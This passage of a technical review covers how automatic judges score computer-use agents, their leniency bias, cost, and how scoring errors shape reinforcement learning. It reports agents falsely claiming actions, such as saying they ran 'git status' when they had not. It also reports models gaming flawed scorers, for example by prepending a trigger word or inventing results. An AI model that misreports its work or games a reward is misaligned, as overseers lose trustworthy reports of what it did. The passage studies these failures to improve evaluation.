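| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 99.8% | 46.3% | 31.1% | 98.8% | 1.5% |
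| Always "fail" | 56.8% | 0% | 100% | 69.7% | 0% | 100% |

On the hard subset, GPT-5.2 has a higher accuracy than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only because most attempts failed and GPT-5.2 rejects more of both the successful and the failed ones. It accepts only 30% of the real successes. Its balanced accuracy is 53.8%, close to the 50% a judge would get by always giving the same answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reaches 68.1%, almost as high as Claude Opus 4.8.

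The table also implies that most errors fall within the hard subset. Claude Opus 4.8 made about 105 errors, 86 of them on these 284 attempts. On the other 735, it and GPT-4o, a much older model, were each right about 97% of the time, so the two models differ almost entirely on the hard attempts. Because the researchers chose those attempts for their difficulty, Claude's 69.7% accuracy on them is not an estimate of its accuracy on an ordinary set of long or complicated tasks.

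Within the hard subset, judges did worst on Windows and best on phones. They were more likely to miss a failure if the agent had misread the screen or clicked in the wrong place. Planning mistakes were easier to detect because they often appear in the agent's written thoughts.

### Leniency bias

Sun and colleagues had a strong model classify the judges' errors, and people checked the classifications. In two-thirds of the errors, a judge had accepted an incomplete task. Wrongly accepted attempts outnumbered wrongly rejected ones by three to one across all 27 judges, and by about two to one for the strongest judges. The benchmark contains somewhat more failures than successes, which explains only a small part of the imbalance.

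Several judges accepted an attempt in which the agent had to run the command "git status" in a terminal. The command never appeared on the screen, although the agent reported that it had. In a Calc task, the agent entered a plausible formula and saved the file. The formula returned zero, even though the figures it was supposed to use were visible and nonzero.

The bias is common but not universal. Sun and colleagues call accepting incomplete tasks the leading error of every judge, but that doesn't fit their figures for GPT-5.2, which rejected about 119 of the 440 successes and accepted only about 45 of the 579 failures. Models from the same developer can also differ greatly, as GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 do.

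A lenient judge can greatly inflate a benchmark score. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, WebVoyager's own judge passes the small agent Fara-7B on 74.6% of the benchmark's tasks, while the Universal Verifier passes it on only 37.9%. The second figure is probably too low, because the Universal Verifier rejected nearly a third of real successes when tested against human labels. If its error rates were the same on WebVoyager, Fara-7B's real success rate would be roughly 49% to 55%.

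### More reasoning, repeated runs and majority votes

Giving a judge more time to reason helps weak models a little and strong models hardly at all. In OSReward, turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by 2.8 points, while a higher reasoning setting raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy by 0.4 points. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 89.0% at medium effort to 90.4% at the highest effort.

When a judge runs again on the same input, 6% to 9% of its verdicts change. Its overall accuracy hardly changes, so these differences largely cancel out in a benchmark score. In training, however, each attempt's reward usually depends on a single verdict, so chance affects which attempts the agent learns from.

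Taking a majority vote among judges helps little because they tend to make the same mistakes. Among the best judges, the average Cohen's kappa between pairs of models was about 0.71. A majority vote by the top three was only about one point more accurate than the best single judge, at several times the cost.

Sun and colleagues point out that on 99% of the attempts, at least one judge in the pool was right, and suggest giving more weight to confident verdicts. The 99% is weak evidence for how well this would work, because a pool that contains both very lenient and very strict judges will nearly always include a correct verdict. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted almost every success and GPT-5.2 rejected most failures, so on 95% or more of the attempts at least one of these two was right, but that doesn't show which one to believe when they disagree.

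The unanimous vote in *CUARewardBench* is more reliable because it gives no verdict when the judges disagree. It can't correct an error that all the judges make. In the preprint's test, all three judges accepted the same nine failed attempts.

A stricter prompt can make a judge less lenient, but it also makes the judge reject more good work. When Lin and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-32B the strict prompt instead of the looser one, its precision rose from 70.9% to 80.0% and its recall fell from 80.6% to 69.1%. Sun and colleagues suggest telling the judge explicitly to verify that the task is complete, but they haven't tested this.

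### Agreement with checkers on phones, websites and desktops

Sun and colleagues also compared judges with the official checkers of three existing benchmarks. The best judges agreed with the checkers on close to 90% of attempts in AndroidWorld, about 84% in WebArena, and roughly three quarters on OSWorld's desktop tasks.

These figures don't measure accuracy, because the checkers make mistakes too. On OSWorld, 88% of the disagreements were attempts that a judge accepted and the checker rejected. Sun and colleagues interpret this as another sign of the leniency bias. But the same kind of disagreement occurs when a judge correctly accepts an unusual solution that the checker rejects. Cui and colleagues found 34 such solutions among Claude's 361 attempts, so even a perfect judge would have disagreed with the checkers on at least 9% of the attempts, and all 34 would have counted as false positives.

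In the review by Wan and colleagues, the person sided with Codex on 48 of its 71 disagreements with the checkers. The checkers were right on the other 23, so checker mistakes probably don't explain all of the disagreement on OSWorld.

### How reliable the human labels are

People also disagree about whether an attempt succeeded. In OSReward, all three annotators gave the same label to 75% of the attempts, so any two agreed on 83.3% on average. Sun and colleagues report a chance-corrected agreement of 0.797, which they call calibrated, but the ordinary calculation would give about 0.66 with a similar mix of successes and failures.

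The final labels should be better than any one annotator's, since senior reviewers settled the disputes. A single annotator's first label probably matched the final one on 80% to 94% of attempts, depending on how often the reviewers sided with the majority and which attempts they dropped. The best judges, at about 90%, are within that range.

Two experts in AgentRewardBench agreed 89.3% of the time, a kappa of about 0.78, but this figure covers only one agent's attempts at WebArena tasks.

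Agreement between two people also doesn't show that their standard is the right one. An expert working with the Universal Verifier's developers at Microsoft reviewed 30 attempts that AgentRewardBench's annotators had labeled successful, and considered 8 to be failures. In one, the user wanted the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, and the agent chose one with a phone screenshot. The sample is small, so the share of disputed successes could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 44%. The expert also applied Microsoft's own guidelines, so some disputes may reflect a stricter definition of success. Under that definition, some of the judges' false negatives would be correct rejections, and their precision could be even lower than reported.

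Annotators can also change their minds when they see a judge's reasoning. In the Browserbase part of CUAVerifierBench, the benchmark Microsoft built to test the Universal Verifier, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts on success. Agreement between annotators rose from 79.6% to 82.5%, but kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53 because the annotators accepted fewer attempts, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 53% to 63%. Both kappa values are low enough that a judge's score on this set depends heavily on whose labels the researchers use.

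Wan and colleagues tested a person under the same conditions as an automatic judge. Their benchmark, CUAStepBench, contains 278 attempts whose outcome was hard to determine from the screenshots. An expert who had not helped label them saw only the instruction, screenshots and actions for each one. The expert's verdicts matched the final labels on 80.9% of the attempts, with an F1 of 82.2%. The best automatic judge, Codex with GPT-5.5, had an F1 of 77.9%.

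The comparison may slightly favor Codex because the researchers had used the same Codex setup to look for suspicious labels. Two annotators corrected 12 of the 51 labels it flagged and removed 7 other attempts that remained in dispute. The expert still did better, but misjudged almost one in five attempts.

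## General models prompted as judges and models trained to judge

A developer who needs a judge can prompt a general model, divide the work among several prompted calls, or fine-tune a model to judge. A single prompt is the quickest to set up, and the extra work of the other two approaches is worthwhile only if it makes the verdicts more accurate or much cheaper.

*Weblica* (2026), a system for building training environments for web agents, gives GPT-4o the instruction, the agent's actions and the screenshots in a single prompt and uses its verdict as the reward. The same judge filtered the demonstrations for the imitation phase, leaving 51,700. GPT-4o agreed with people 88% of the time in Weblica's own check and 81.0% of the time in OSReward, where the tasks, agents and prompt were different.

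### A critic made of several calls

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Themis*, divide the judging among four roles, each a prompted vision-language model:

1. The Selector reads the attempt and picks its milestones, the steps at which something necessary should have happened. For each one, it writes down the expected result and why the task requires it.
2. The Verifier takes one milestone at a time. It compares the screenshots before and after the action and decides whether the expected result occurred.
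3. The Reviewer looks for gaps in the evidence, such as a requirement that no milestone covers. If it finds one, the Selector revises the list and the Verifier checks again.
4. The Judge reads the whole exchange along with the attempt and returns 1 or 0.

In the March task, the Selector might list the new sheet name and the PDF export. The Reviewer could then flag that no item covers saving the workbook, and the Verifier would check the screenshots taken around the Ctrl+S keypress.

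To test the system, Li and colleagues assembled OmniGUIRewardBench, which contains 1,409 attempts by eight agents on Android, Ubuntu, Windows, macOS and the web. The attempts come from five existing benchmarks, whose checkers labeled 700 of them as successes and 709 as failures.

The table compares OS-Themis with two simpler judges. ZeroGUI's judge is given the last two screenshots. DigiRL's judge checks states one at a time and accepts the attempt as soon as a state seems to satisfy the instruction. The lower rows show OS-Themis with one role removed. All of them use Qwen3-VL-235B.

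| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiRL's judge | 67.4% | 66.6% | 69.0% |
| ZeroGUI's judge | 79.6% | 85.5% | 70.9% |
| OS-Themis | 88.0% | 92.8% | 82.3% |
| No Selector: the Verifier checks every step | 83.3% | 79.7% | 88.9% |
| No Verifier: every milestone counts as reached | 81.9% | 77.2% | 90.1% |
| No Reviewer | 86.9% | 85.7% | 88.4% |
| No Judge: every milestone must pass | 52.5% | 89.7% | 5.0% |

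The Reviewer hardly affects accuracy, but it makes the system stricter. Li and colleagues chose the stricter setting for training because a false positive reinforces wrong behavior. OS-Themis can't require every milestone to pass, because agents often make a mistake and recover. That rule rejects 95% of the successful attempts, as the last row shows.

Averaged over eight models, OS-Themis was 81.6% accurate and ZeroGUI's judge was 73.9%. Part of this difference comes from GPT-5-mini, which accepted only 2.9% of the successful runs when given ZeroGUI's prompt. Without GPT-5-mini, the gap is about six points. Some of that gap may come from giving the judge more than two screenshots.

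Wan and colleagues compared OS-Themis with CUAJudge, which uses a single request. With Qwen3-VL-8B on the human-labeled CUAStepBench, CUAJudge had an F1 of 66.7% and OS-Themis 59.8%. The model was small, and they developed a competing judge, but the result suggests that dividing the work across several requests doesn't always help.

The checkers' errors also limit how accurately OmniGUIRewardBench scores measure a judge. The reviewer sided with Codex against the checkers on 48 of about 1,000 attempts. If the reviewer was right, even a perfect judge would score only about 95%.

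Li and colleagues also compared all three approaches as training rewards. The trained reward model came from another project, SEAgent. The table shows the agents' success rates on AndroidWorld, where one percentage point is roughly one task.

| Reward | Qwen3-VL-4B agent | Qwen3-VL-8B agent |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45.3% | 47.6% |
| Trained reward model (SEAgent) | 47.8% | 50.0% |
| Single prompt (ZeroGUI, 235B judge) | 46.1% | 51.7% |
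| OS-Themis, 8B judge | 50.9% | 53.4% |
| OS-Themis, 235B judge | 51.3% | 54.7% |

OS-Themis produced the best agent at both sizes, and using a judge with 8 billion parameters instead of 235 billion lowered the score by only about one point. The single prompt and the trained model each beat the other once, so this experiment doesn't establish which is better.

### Earlier trained reward models

*WebRL* (2024) generates new web tasks from the ones its agent failed. Because these tasks have no ready-made checkers, the system uses a trained outcome reward model. Weights & Biases' *WEBRL Researchers advance web Agents with RL* describes it as a language-model classifier that checks the final state of the page and returns 1 or 0. The released version is a Llama 3.1 8B model, according to the copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms. Llama 3.1 accepts only text, so this judge cannot process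 screenshots.

Xue and colleagues trained a small model, WebJudge-7B, to rate screenshots for WebJudge, but a general model still gives the verdict. They trained WebJudge-7B on the outputs of four larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7.

ByteDance's UI-TARS-2 is both the agent and the judge. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes scripts that score games and a language model that compares answers to research questions with reference answers. For open-ended tasks on 690 websites, which have no such scripts or reference answers, UI-TARS-2 scores its own attempts from the full text history and the last five screenshots. ByteDance trained it to judge using labeled examples and a separate round of reinforcement learning. One risk is that the judge may repeat the agent's errors, such as misreading the same dialog.

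### How OS-Shepherd learned from agreeing judges

Labeling a large training set by hand would have taken too long, so Sun and colleagues had several strong general models judge each attempt, with varying numbers of screenshots. They kept an attempt only if the verdicts were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest judges disagreed. About 85% of the attempts passed.

The resulting dataset, OS-Shepherd-100K, has 96,600 training examples from about 70,000 attempts. Each example includes the agreed verdict and one judge's written reasoning, usually Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

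In the first stage of training, Qwen3.5-9B learned to reproduce the reasoning and the verdicts. It still had trouble with false successes, which are failed attempts whose records look like completed tasks.

The second stage used about 3,100 attempts, mostly false successes. Sun and colleagues looked for attempts that the model's most likely verdict got wrong but some randomly sampled verdicts got right, since these give GRPO the mixed scores it needs. The model judged each attempt eight times. Each verdict scored 1 if it was correct, 0.1 if it was wrong but in the required format, and 0 if it was in the wrong format.

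| Model | Accuracy | Success recall | Failure recall | Balanced accuracy, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.7% | 98.9% | 59.9% | 55.9% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.1% | 86.6% | 86.0% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 82.2% | 92.4% | 74.5% | 60.3% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 85.6% | 85.0% | 86.2% | 64.3% |

Before training, the 9B model accepted about 232 of OSReward's 579 failed attempts. After training, it accepted about 81, but it rejected about 59 of the 440 successes, up from 5. Sun and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in accuracy to the first stage. The second stage mainly raised failure recall while lowering success recall. Raising the success threshold of a judge that returns a numerical score could have a similar effect.

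The 35B model's balanced accuracy was only 2.4 points higher than the 9B model's on the hard subset and no higher on the full set. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the 35B model activates only about 3 billion parameters per token.

### How SeekJudge-9B grew from 20 labeled attempts

Wan and colleagues used distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate larger ones. A person labeled about 20 attempts, called seeds, giving each step a class and each whole attempt seven scores, such as how much of the task the agent completed and how reliable the evidence of failure is.

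Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used the seeds to revise the prompt that defines success for the teachers. It used Codex's descriptions of about 1,000 other attempts to revise a second prompt, which governs what to ask about the screenshots and when to stop.

DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash used the finished prompts to judge attempts at 10,905 tasks. DeepSeek read the text timeline and chose the questions, and Gemini read the screenshots. Their recorded inputs and outputs became 45,416 training examples covering all four of SeekJudge's roles. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on these examples took about 41 hours on eight A6000 graphics cards.

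A small statistical model then combines the seven scores into one. For reinforcement learning, Wan and colleagues fitted a separate version on about 1,000 attempts labeled by OSWorld's checkers. This version uses only five of the scores, because the other two describe the task and would be the same for every attempt in a GRPO group. The judge can replace a checker as the reward, but here it still relied on checkers for calibration.

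SeekJudge-9B had an F1 of 76.6% on AgentRewardBench, 85.1% on OmniGUIRewardBench and 74.2% on CUAStepBench. The same framework with an untrained Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.2%, 77.3% and 71.3%. Some of the difference may come from the newer base model.

### What the verdicts cost

Sun and colleagues give the example of a modest training run with 200 updates, 16 tasks per update and 16 attempts per task, which needs 200 × 16 × 16 = 51,200 verdicts. At May 2026 prices, these would cost about \$4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8, \$2,300 with GPT-5.5 and \$68 with OS-Shepherd-9B. The OS-Shepherd-9B figure is an estimate based on market prices for a model of that size. A lab that runs the model itself pays for its own computing instead.

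The next table shows what each judge costs for OSReward's 1,019 attempts, including two inexpensive commercial models.

| Judge | Cost | Balanced accuracy, all | Failure recall, all | Balanced accuracy, hard subset | Failure recall, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | \$86.04 | 90.0% | 88.9% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | \$45.44 | 89.8% | 87.8% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | \$2.17 | 87.0% | 80.2% | 62.8% | 46.5% |
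| Gemini 3 Flash | \$2.02 | 88.2% | 79.8% | 65.2% | 44.4% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | \$1.36 | 86.3% | 86.0% | 61.9% | 57.6% |

OS-Shepherd-9B is 30 to 60 times cheaper than the two strongest models, but only about a third cheaper than Gemini 3 Flash, which would cost about \$100 for the same training run. Sun and colleagues say their model leads similarly priced judges on the hard subset, which is true of plain accuracy but not of balanced accuracy, where Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini both score higher. OS-Shepherd's real advantages are that it catches more failures and that anyone can run it.

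The \$68 also leaves out the cost of creating the judge. Sun and colleagues collected 321,631 verdicts for the training data. At GPT-5.5's average price in the table, that many verdicts would cost about \$14,000, as much as judging six of the example runs with GPT-5.5. A lab that uses the released model avoids this expense, but a lab that needs a judge for its own software may have to pay it.

The price per verdict may not matter much for a small experiment. The 4,800 verdicts in SeekJudge's training run would cost about \$400 with Claude Opus 4.8.

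### Judging while the agent works

A slow judge also delays training, because the graphics processors sit idle until it returns a verdict. Wan and colleagues shorten this delay by starting the judging before the attempt ends. SeekJudge writes each entry of its text timeline while the environment carries out the next actions and the agent's processors would otherwise be idle. Only the final reading of the timeline and any questions about screenshots must wait until the attempt is over.

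In training runs with Qwen3-VL-8B, this cut the overhead, mostly time spent waiting for the judge, from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds per round of interaction. The whole round shortened by 17%, from 58.5 to 48.8 seconds. Overhead fell most on Chrome tasks, from 24.1 to 8.1 seconds.

Other judges can use the same method for any work that doesn't depend on later steps. WebJudge, for example, could rate screenshots as they arrive, but a judge that puts the entire attempt into one request must wait until the attempt ends.

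### Mistakes that the teachers share

Requiring agreement doesn't remove errors that all the judges make. In the CUARewardBench preprint, nine failed attempts passed the unanimous vote. If an attempt like these enters OS-Shepherd's training data, it will be labeled a success, and the reinforcement learning stage would reward the model for accepting it. The filter may also discard the disputed attempts that a judge most needs to learn from.

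The results give little sign that OS-Shepherd surpassed its main teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro. OS-Shepherd-9B has a balanced accuracy of 86.3% on all of OSReward and 61.9% on the hard subset, compared with Gemini's 88.2% and 61.6%. SeekJudge-9B also came close to a stronger pair of models in the same framework, with an F1 of 74.2% on CUAStepBench against the pair's 74.9%. In both cases, training made good judging cheaper but not clearly more accurate.

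Li and colleagues warn of a related problem with prompted critics: the four roles in OS-Themis can reinforce one another's biases, for example by penalizing legitimate work in unusual layouts designed for accessibility. But a developer can switch a prompted critic to a better model when one appears, while a trained judge keeps the errors it learned from its teacher models until someone retrains it.

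### New applications and changing agents

Sun and colleagues tested OS-Shepherd on OSWorld, AndroidWorld and WebArena, using the benchmarks' checkers as the reference. It was the best open judge on the first two and close to the leading commercial models on WebArena. On OSWorld and AndroidWorld, the 9B model caught far more failures than general Qwen judges did, but its balanced accuracy was roughly the same, so mainly its strictness carried over to these benchmarks.

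The training data included much of the benchmarks' software but none of their tasks. The phone data came from a collection built around AndroidWorld's environment, some web data came from WebArena's sites, and the Ubuntu machine extended OSWorld's setup. The tests therefore show that OS-Shepherd can judge new tasks, but they provide less evidence of how well it judges tasks in unfamiliar applications.

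CUAStepBench covers a wider range of applications, 177 in all. Wan and colleagues measured an F1 of 68.4% for OS-Shepherd-9B on the benchmark's deliberately difficult attempts, almost the same as the 68.5% for CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini.

SeekJudge's strong result on AgentRewardBench has a similar limitation. Its training tasks differed from the test tasks, but some came from the same web benchmarks. The statistical model that combines its scores was also fitted to labels from all three test sets. When Wan and colleagues refitted that model on one other benchmark, F1 stayed within about one point on AgentRewardBench and 1.3 points on OmniGUIRewardBench. On CUAStepBench, it fell from 74.2% to between 70.1% and 74.1%, depending on which benchmark they used for refitting.

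A trained judge may also have to evaluate agents whose behavior differs from its training examples. Xue and colleagues trained WebJudge-7B on attempts by three agents and tested it on three others. Agreement with people on the new agents averaged 86.0% when WebJudge-7B selected the screenshots and 84.1% when o4-mini handled every step. On AgentRewardBench, which has different tasks, WebJudge-7B had lower precision than the o4-mini version (75.7% against 82.0%) but higher recall (58.0% against 47.8%).

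Those tests used fixed sets of attempts, but during reinforcement learning the agent keeps changing toward whatever the judge accepts. OS-Shepherd's training data includes attempts by five families of models, which should help it cope with different styles of work, but OSReward's agents all come from four of those families. Wan and colleagues calibrated SeekJudge for reinforcement learning on attempts the agents made before that training began, and kept the calibration fixed for the rest of the run.

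## How scoring errors change what the agent learns

Two scorers with the same number of errors can train very different agents, because it matters which attempts they misjudge. In the simplest case, errors are random, and the scorer accepts every successful attempt with one probability and every failed attempt with a lower one, regardless of how the agent succeeded or failed.

### Random errors weaken the signal

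Let p be the agent's true success rate on a task, s the scorer's recall and f its false positive rate. A successful attempt earns 1 with probability s, and a failed one earns 1 with probability f, so:

average reward = s × p + f × (1 − p) = f + (s − f) × p

The constant f doesn't affect learning, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. The rest of the average reward grows with the true success rate p as long as s is larger than f. With s = 0.8 and f = 0.2, raising p by ten percentage points raises the average reward by six. Random errors therefore reduce the reward for improvement, but they don't reverse the direction of learning.

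Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rate or Fate?* by flipping correct verdicts at random on Python programming tasks. Their model solved 12.8% of the problems before training and 20.8% after training with correct scores. With s − f at 0.7, it reached 18.6%. With s − f at zero, it barely improved, to 13.4%. At −0.1, where the scorer accepted failures more often than successes, it fell to 0.16%.

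Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors change how fast a model learns but not where it ends up. This assumes unlimited training and no penalty for drifting from the original model. Many training runs include such a penalty. Random errors weaken the reward signal, so the penalty offsets it sooner and the agent stops improving at a lower success rate.

### A lenient and a strict judge

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which the errors change too. Let q = f + (s − f) × p be the share of attempts that the scorer accepts. In a large group, the average advantage of a success exceeds that of a failure by (s − f) ÷ √(q(1 − q)). With a perfect scorer, the difference would be 1 ÷ √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the first by the second gives the share of the useful signal that survives:

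signal = (s − f) × √( p(1 − p) ÷ (q(1 − q)) )

This is also the correlation between the score and the truth, which is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for an uninformative one.

The table applies the formula to two invented judges. The lenient one has s = 0.8 and f = 0.2, and the strict one has s = 0.6 and f = 0.02. Their values of s − f are almost the same, 0.60 and 0.58.

| True success rate | Lenient judge: precision | Signal | Strict judge: precision | Signal |
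|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 0.41 | 77% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 80% | 0.60 | 97% | 0.63 |
| 70% | 90% | 0.57 | 99% | 0.54 |
| 90% | 97% | 0.41 | over 99% | 0.35 |

The strict judge is much better on hard tasks, where most of the lenient judge's rewards go to failed attempts. Above a success rate of about 59%, the lenient judge is better, because there are fewer failures to accept by mistake and wrongly rejected successes matter more. At a 70% success rate, 49% of the attempts that the strict judge rejects were successful, compared with 37% for the lenient judge.

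Rad and colleagues also compared the two kinds of error with s − f fixed at 0.3. The model reached 16.0% when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when all were false positives. The formula predicts this order, since the signal at the model's initial success rate would be 0.52 and 0.23, respectively. They present their analysis of late training as support for this result, but it favors the opposite kind of scorer, because the last failures disappear faster if the scorer never rejects a success. The two results are compatible if a strict scorer helps early in training and hurts late, as in the table.

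### When every attempt in a group failed

When the agent succeeds on 10% of attempts, 43% of groups of eight attempts contain no success. A perfect scorer would give every attempt in such a group 0, and the agent would learn nothing from the group. The lenient judge accepts at least one of the eight failures with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, and the strict judge does so with probability 1 − 0.98⁸, or 15%.

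If all eight attempts in a group fail but the judge accepts one, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. DAPO discards groups with identical scores, but it would keep this group because the false positive makes the scores differ. Larger groups are more likely to contain a false positive. In a group of 64 failed attempts, even the strict judge would accept at least one 73% of the time.

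The opposite happens when all eight attempts succeed. A single attempt wrongly scored as a failure then receives all the negative advantage, and the strict judge makes at least one such error in 98% of these groups. Random errors favor different behavior each time, so they tend to cancel out over many groups, though they make training noisier.

Scoring errors can do less harm when they affect every attempt in a group equally. If a checker's stored answer is out of date and it rejects all eight attempts, the agent learns nothing from the task, but it doesn't learn anything wrong either. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared shared and separate errors on programming tasks. When they inverted all the scores in 10% of groups, their main model's best result on held-out problems was 0.891, close to the 0.900 it reached with correct scores. Inverting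 the scores of 10% of individual attempts lowered it to 0.864. Inverting a whole group's scores reverses its advantages, but the correct groups outweigh it. Separate errors disrupt the ranking of attempts within many groups. The comparison used only two to six training runs per setting and 90 held-out problems.

### ZeroGUI's test of which error does more harm

Yang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroGUI*, tested the question by training a GUI agent, UI-TARS-7B, on tasks written by GPT-4o, with Qwen2.5-VL-32B as the judge. The standard judge received every screenshot, while the version that Li and colleagues later tested under the name ZeroGUI received only two.

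Yang and colleagues varied the judge in three ways. They showed it every screenshot or only the last one, and they included or withheld the agent's text, which can mislead a judge. They also replaced the single verdict with four and rewarded an attempt only if all four were positive. For each design, they measured precision and recall on a sample of attempts that people had labeled, then trained an agent and tested it on OSWorld tasks in Chrome, Thunderbird and the VLC media player.

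The percentages they report fit a sample with 47 real successes, which gives the counts in the table.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Trained agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots and the agent's text | 44.3% | 74.5% | 35 | 44 | 24.0% |
| Screenshots only | 53.7% | 61.7% | 29 | 25 | 25.6% |
| Screenshots only, four unanimous verdicts | 61.5% | 51.1% | 24 | 15 | 27.2% |

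Training with the highest-recall judge produced the worst agent, while training with the lowest-recall judge produced the best. A judge that saw only the final screenshot had low precision (47.5%) and recall (40.4%), and its agent also did poorly. The differences between agents are small. Repeated evaluations of the same agent on the full benchmark varied by about one point, and these tests covered fewer tasks.

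Yang and colleagues suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives because a positive reward shows the agent what to do, while a negative one only rules out one of many wrong approaches. But negative scores still carry some information. When the researchers trained the agent only on accepted attempts, collecting new ones as it improved, its success rate was 24.5%. Reinforcement learning, which also uses rejected attempts, reached 27.2%.

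*GSAR* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a critic for phone agents, which rarely rejected good work but often accepted bad work. Its rewards were too high, and the agent trained on them was weaker and less stable. Plesner and colleagues trained a model with a 4-billion-parameter judge whose recall was above 90%. The judge's scores kept rising while the model's real performance fell. The model's best result was 0.704, compared with 0.871 for a model trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge. They caution that this doesn't prove precision matters more than recall, because they ran each judge only once and a judge's precision also falls when the model it scores gets worse.

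### How much recall to give up

Li and colleagues work out when a stricter judge is worth its lost recall. Suppose a change lowers recall, s, by δ and the false positive rate, f, by Δ. Then s − f grows only if Δ is larger than δ, but precision rises under a weaker condition, s × Δ > f × δ. Precision can therefore improve while s − f shrinks, as happens between the lenient and the strict judge above.

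The Reviewer in OS-Themis meets both conditions. It lowered recall by about six points, and the reported precision implies that the false positive rate fell by about eight points, from 14.6% to 6.3%. For an agent that succeeds 10% of the time, these changes would raise the signal from 0.53 to 0.66.

A judge can also be too strict. One that rejects every failure but accepts only 10% of successes has perfect precision. At a success rate of 10%, however, its signal is 0.30, lower than the lenient judge's 0.41, and 92% of groups of eight would contain no accepted attempt. *Checking the Checkers* lists whether to maximize precision or s − f as an open disagreement. The formula suggests that the better judge depends on how often the agent succeeds, so neither approach is right at every stage.

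False negatives are a larger problem in training that scores individual actions. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on recorded demonstrations and compares each proposed action with the recorded one. If the agent presses Ctrl+S where the demonstrator used the File menu, the comparison marks a correct action as wrong. GUI-Libra reduces the effect of these errors by penalizing drift from the original model and giving less weight to negative scores that may be unreliable.

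### When the errors depend on what the agent does

All these calculations assume random errors, but ZeroGUI's results suggest that its judge mostly repeated its errors on the same failures. The judge accepted 25 failures with a single verdict. When acceptance required four unanimous verdicts, it still accepted 15, though at most about five should have passed if the errors were random.

Errors like these let the false positive rate change during training. Suppose a judge of the March task accepts 80% of correct attempts, 80% of attempts that fail only because the agent didn't save, and 2% of other failures. If unsaved attempts make up a tenth of the failures at first, f is about 0.10 and s − f is 0.70, so the judge looks good. Training then removes the other failures, because they rarely earn a reward. Once unsaved attempts are the only failures left, f is 0.80 and s − f is zero. The agent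 now earns the same average reward whether or not it saves, so more training won't teach it to save.

*Checking the Checkers* reports a similar change outside reinforcement learning. A scorer without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested systematic errors by training models on decimal arithmetic with a scorer that accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", one model learned to begin its answers with that word and still did most of the arithmetic correctly. When the word was "python", it learned to write code-like text followed by a made-up result. *Checking the Checkers* gives the final accuracy as 85.6% with a correct scorer, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

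Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the behavior that triggers the error appears before training, and whether attempts that include it do better or worse than average. When a common behavior is associated with worse attempts, performance can collapse; when it is associated with better ones, performance usually levels off too early. A rare behavior associated with worse attempts tends to disappear before it does any harm.

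Systematic false negatives were less damaging in the same experiments, because a model can learn to avoid them. When the scorer rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved almost normally. But if a scorer rejects every attempt at a category of tasks, the model can't learn that category.

A scorer's initial error rate did not reliably predict how good the trained model would be. One scorer accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the correct one, above or below it. Another accepted them on only one side, so it made fewer errors at the start, but training with it produced a worse model. The one-sided errors probably pushed the model toward answers that were consistently too high or too low.

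Systematic false positives do the most harm when training makes the behavior behind them more common, which doesn't always happen. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied gaps in an existing set of programming tests and found that close to half of the undeserved reward went to code that was actually wrong. According to *Checking the Checkers*, training on these tests inflated the reward but didn't change accuracy on held-out problems, and false positives did not increase over 800 steps.

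## Training on a judge compared with training on a checker

A direct way to compare the two kinds of reward is to train the same agent twice on the same tasks, once with a checker's scores and once with a judge's. For years, researchers trained agents on judges without making this comparison. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) describes agents that learned only from a vision-language model's reward while the software logged the true reward. Both rewards rose during training, but a gap between them persisted. An agent can therefore learn from a judge's reward, but comparing that reward with a checker's requires training a second agent on the checker.

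In 2026, Wan and colleagues published what they believe is the first experiment to replace a benchmark's own checkers with a judge in training and compare the results. Cao and colleagues had made a related comparison on WeChat tasks, but they changed the apps along with the reward.

### The SeekJudge experiment

Wan and colleagues trained two base models, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, separately on three groups of OSWorld tasks: Chrome (23 training and 23 test tasks), LibreOffice's presentation program Impress (24 and 23), and the Ubuntu operating system (12 and 12). They used four rewards: OSWorld's checkers, CUAJudge, OS-Themis and SeekJudge, which reads a text timeline and asks questions about single screenshots. They trained each of the 24 combinations of model, task group and reward for 75 steps, and kept training otherwise identical within each group.

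Every 15 steps, the agent attempted the test tasks three times, and the checkers scored the attempts. The test figures in the table are averages over these five checkpoints. The training figures cover the whole run and also use the checkers' scores.

| Reward | UI-TARS-1.5-7B: training tasks | Test tasks | Qwen3-VL-8B: training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | 46.55% | 22.91% | 56.15% | 30.15% |
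| CUAJudge | 37.72% | 24.50% | 45.49% | 25.11% |
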